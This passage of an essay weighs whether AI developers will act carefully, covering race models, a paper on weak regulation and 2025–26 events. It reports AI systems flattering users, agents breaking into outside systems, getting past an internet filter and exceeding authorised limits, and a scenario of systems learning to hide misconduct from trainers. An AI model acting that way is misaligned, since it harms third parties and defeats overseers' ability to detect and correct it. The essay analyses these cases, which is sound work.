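These results depend on strong assumptions. There is one winner, precautions only slow a team down, and every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Today, several companies sell similar AI systems, and a company can lose customers over an unsafe one, so finishing first is probably worth less than the model assumes. But a team that underestimates the danger would take more risk than the formulas predict. The result about information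 is about knowing how capable each team is, so it is not an argument against publishing safety test results.

### Rules that apply to only one company

A government could try to prevent this kind of carelessness by setting a minimum safety level. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum can make a product less safe if it applies only to the company that adapts an AI model for a particular use.

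In the model, a general-purpose AI company first works on the safety of its technology, and a specialist, such as the medical software firm, then does more safety work. The two share the revenue, but each pays for its own work, and doing twice as much costs four times as much.

An earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues gives a simple example in which revenue equals the final level of safety and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the software firm to reach 0.49, which is slightly less than the product already reaches. The AI company now adds nothing and leaves all the work to the firm, because it knows the firm has to reach 0.49 from any starting point.

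| Minimum required | AI company adds | Software firm adds | Final safety | AI company's profit | Software firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, software firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, software firm only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the AI company, 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

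The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower minimum reduces safety more. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the AI company stop contributing, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. A minimum of 0.6 improves safety, but the AI company takes all of the firm's profit by doing just enough to keep the firm in business.

Both companies earn more in the last row than with no regulation, and the product is twice as safe. But they wouldn't reach that outcome by themselves, because once the AI company had added its 0.50, the firm would earn more by adding only 0.25. The AI company would expect this and add less. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

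In the later version of the paper, the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without it. A minimum for the specialist can backfire only if it is at or below the unregulated level, and a rule that covers only the AI company can't backfire. In simulations, the problem persisted even when the companies could renegotiate how they shared the revenue.

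The main assumption is that safety is a single quantity to which either company can add. The firm can test the triage tool thoroughly, but it can't retrain the underlying model if the model hides its mistakes. If the firm couldn't meet the minimum without work that only the AI company could do, the AI company would lose the sale by skipping that work. This would give it a reason to do the work, provided that regulators could tell when it was missing. Laufer and colleagues mostly model one company at each stage and leave open what competition would change. An AI company with thousands of customers might not adjust its work to a minimum that applied only to hospital software.

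In an account for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer uses a clinical-notes application as an example and recommends asking what each company along the chain needs to contribute. The EU has avoided the order that could backfire by starting with general-purpose models. But the only minimum for how well the triage tool recognises a heart attack comes from medical-device law and applies to the software firm. Nobody has measured whether rules like this lead AI companies to do less safety work.

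### Four views of how developers will behave

These models can't establish how careful real developers will be, and people who study AI disagree about it.

In a 2019 interview, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected problems to appear before they became catastrophic. He thought developers would fix them, because nobody wants an AI that works against its makers. He estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that, without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, AI would not cause an existential catastrophe. He also doubted that developers would race, because going slightly faster would gain them only slightly more influence over the future while raising the risk of extinction for everyone, including the winner.

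This corresponds to the part of the race model in which nobody knows anyone's capability. All teams then choose complete safety when μ is at least e times n, so Shah's prediction holds if cutting corners gains little or if the teams don't mind losing to one another. He said he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the danger was real, or if racing could give one of them a decisive advantage. He was much more pessimistic about a sudden jump in capability, and put the chance of disaster in that case at 70 per cent, though he was very unsure of the figure. Shah has since joined Google DeepMind and led a 2025 paper on its approach to safety. The paper accepts that developers can deal with most problems by watching for them and fixing them, but not with harms so severe that they mustn't happen even once.

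Adam Gleave, another researcher interviewed in 2019, also expected developers to solve safety problems eventually. But according to Shah's summary, he thought the field was paying too little attention to the science and engineering needed for reliable systems, and he would have been more worried if he had seen signs of an arms race. Gleave later co-founded FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In one project, he and his colleagues trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in more than 97 per cent of games by exploiting a blind spot. Later defences stopped the known attacks but failed against newly trained opponents. This supports his concern about reliability and suggests that fixing known examples of a problem may not fix the underlying problem.

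According to Shah, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, thought in 2019 that trial and error would only produce fixes that appeared to work. They expected developers to patch a faulty system and put it back into use.

MIRI has more recently argued that even diligent developers can't run the most important test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, but then have to rely on it when it is strong enough to do so. Fooling a weak AI into thinking it could take over isn't a good substitute, because an AI that can be fooled differs from one that can't. The page compares this to testing whether a colleague would abuse power over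 a whole country by making him the mock dictator of a town, where he knows the townspeople can still stop him.

Developers could reply that if AI improves gradually, each generation provides evidence about the next. MIRI answers that this evidence still depends on an untested theory of how an AI changes as it becomes more capable. This argument is strongest for an AI that could overpower people. It matters little for the triage tool, because the hospital can test the tool on its own wards before relying on it.

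*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a scenario that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog Cold Takes in 2023, describes how companies that seem careful could still fail. They train their AI systems not to give false or harmful answers, visible problems become rarer, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later systems fake research data and steal money. The companies train them to stop, but the systems also learn from this training to avoid getting caught. The falling number of incidents then looks like proof of success. Karnofsky considers the details very unlikely to match the future, so the scenario is an illustration rather than evidence. It still identifies a weakness in Shah's argument, because developers can fix only the problems they notice.

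Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident about the organisations that use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives people time to find problems and set rules. In an article later that year with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster progress, they agreed that a very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the next few years.

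Evidence from hospitals for their view is mixed. Hospitals adopted generative AI quickly, but mostly for writing up conversations, where a doctor can correct mistakes. Hundreds of hospitals also adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had shown how many cases it missed. Slow adoption by customers also does not protect against what an AI company does with its own models during training, when no customer is involved.

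### Developers' choices in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of ChatGPT that most people used, and it became so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, as Shah would have expected, by withdrawing the update within days. But it admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the new behaviour slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because other tests and trial users were positive. Heeding the expert testers' warning could have prevented the problem.

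In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic took this precaution before any harm had occurred, which fits Shah's view better than the race model. But the safeguards didn't require Anthropic to give up its place in the race, so they were a mild test of how much the company would sacrifice.

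Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a policy based on safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This closely resembles the race model's result for public information, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would let less careful developers get ahead. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic had promised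 to take care before any harm occurred, and it weakened that promise without waiting to see whether it could keep it when a pause became expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cyber tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Anthropic had dropped its pledge six months earlier but paused anyway, so a company's written promises are a poor guide to whether it will pause.

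These pauses were mainly responses to harm, because other organisations' systems had already been broken into. OpenAI also took one precaution before Astra was known to have caused any harm. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported at the time.

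Commercial pressure can't fully explain the incidents. LawAI (2026), which studies law and AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has no product to launch. It may still have felt pressure to finish its tests quickly, but a lack of skill or information is at least as plausible a cause, and neither larger fines nor slower competition between developers would fully correct that.

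On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

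If the chatbot incident was the main cause, OpenAI had become much quicker to react. In June, its staff let a test continue after the agents probed the company's own network, while in September it responded to a small breach by stopping far more than the run where it happened. That supports Shah's expectation that developers learn from warning signs. But an agent had got round OpenAI's network controls again only two months after the July attack, so the first repairs had not solved the general problem, as MIRI would have predicted. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the decision with the company that was losing money from the pause.

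OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case among these events of a company taking care before any harm occurred, because OpenAI found the fault itself and acted before any customer could use the model.

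It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have done the same a year earlier. The decision was partly a response to earlier harm, since it followed a summer of public incidents, and another incident would probably have badly damaged the company. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost less than a company with no other product would have. The model failed a test openly, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a fault it can see, but it has no bearing on MIRI's concern about an AI that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

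**The call to slow down.** Dario Amodei made his September promise of embedded evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that also proposed that companies coordinate on the speed of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to act alone only on the evaluators. The race model would predict this choice, because hosting an evaluator slows a company very little, whereas a company that slows down alone gives up its lead.

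Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Later that month, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Meta's delay suggests that a company can be careful without an agreement. But one large developer continuing at full speed can make it hard for the others to slow down, even if they would all prefer to.

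A binding rule could solve this, as a rule for both companies does in Laufer and colleagues' example. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, possibly for this reason, although such rules could also burden its smaller competitors. A private agreement would be harder to arrange because companies that jointly decide to slow down may break competition law. They would also have to show one another how far their models had advanced, since nobody would keep to a slower pace without knowing that the others had slowed too. In the race model, knowing how far rivals have advanced makes the leader less careful, so if the agreement collapsed, the companies could end up in a more dangerous race than the one they tried to stop.
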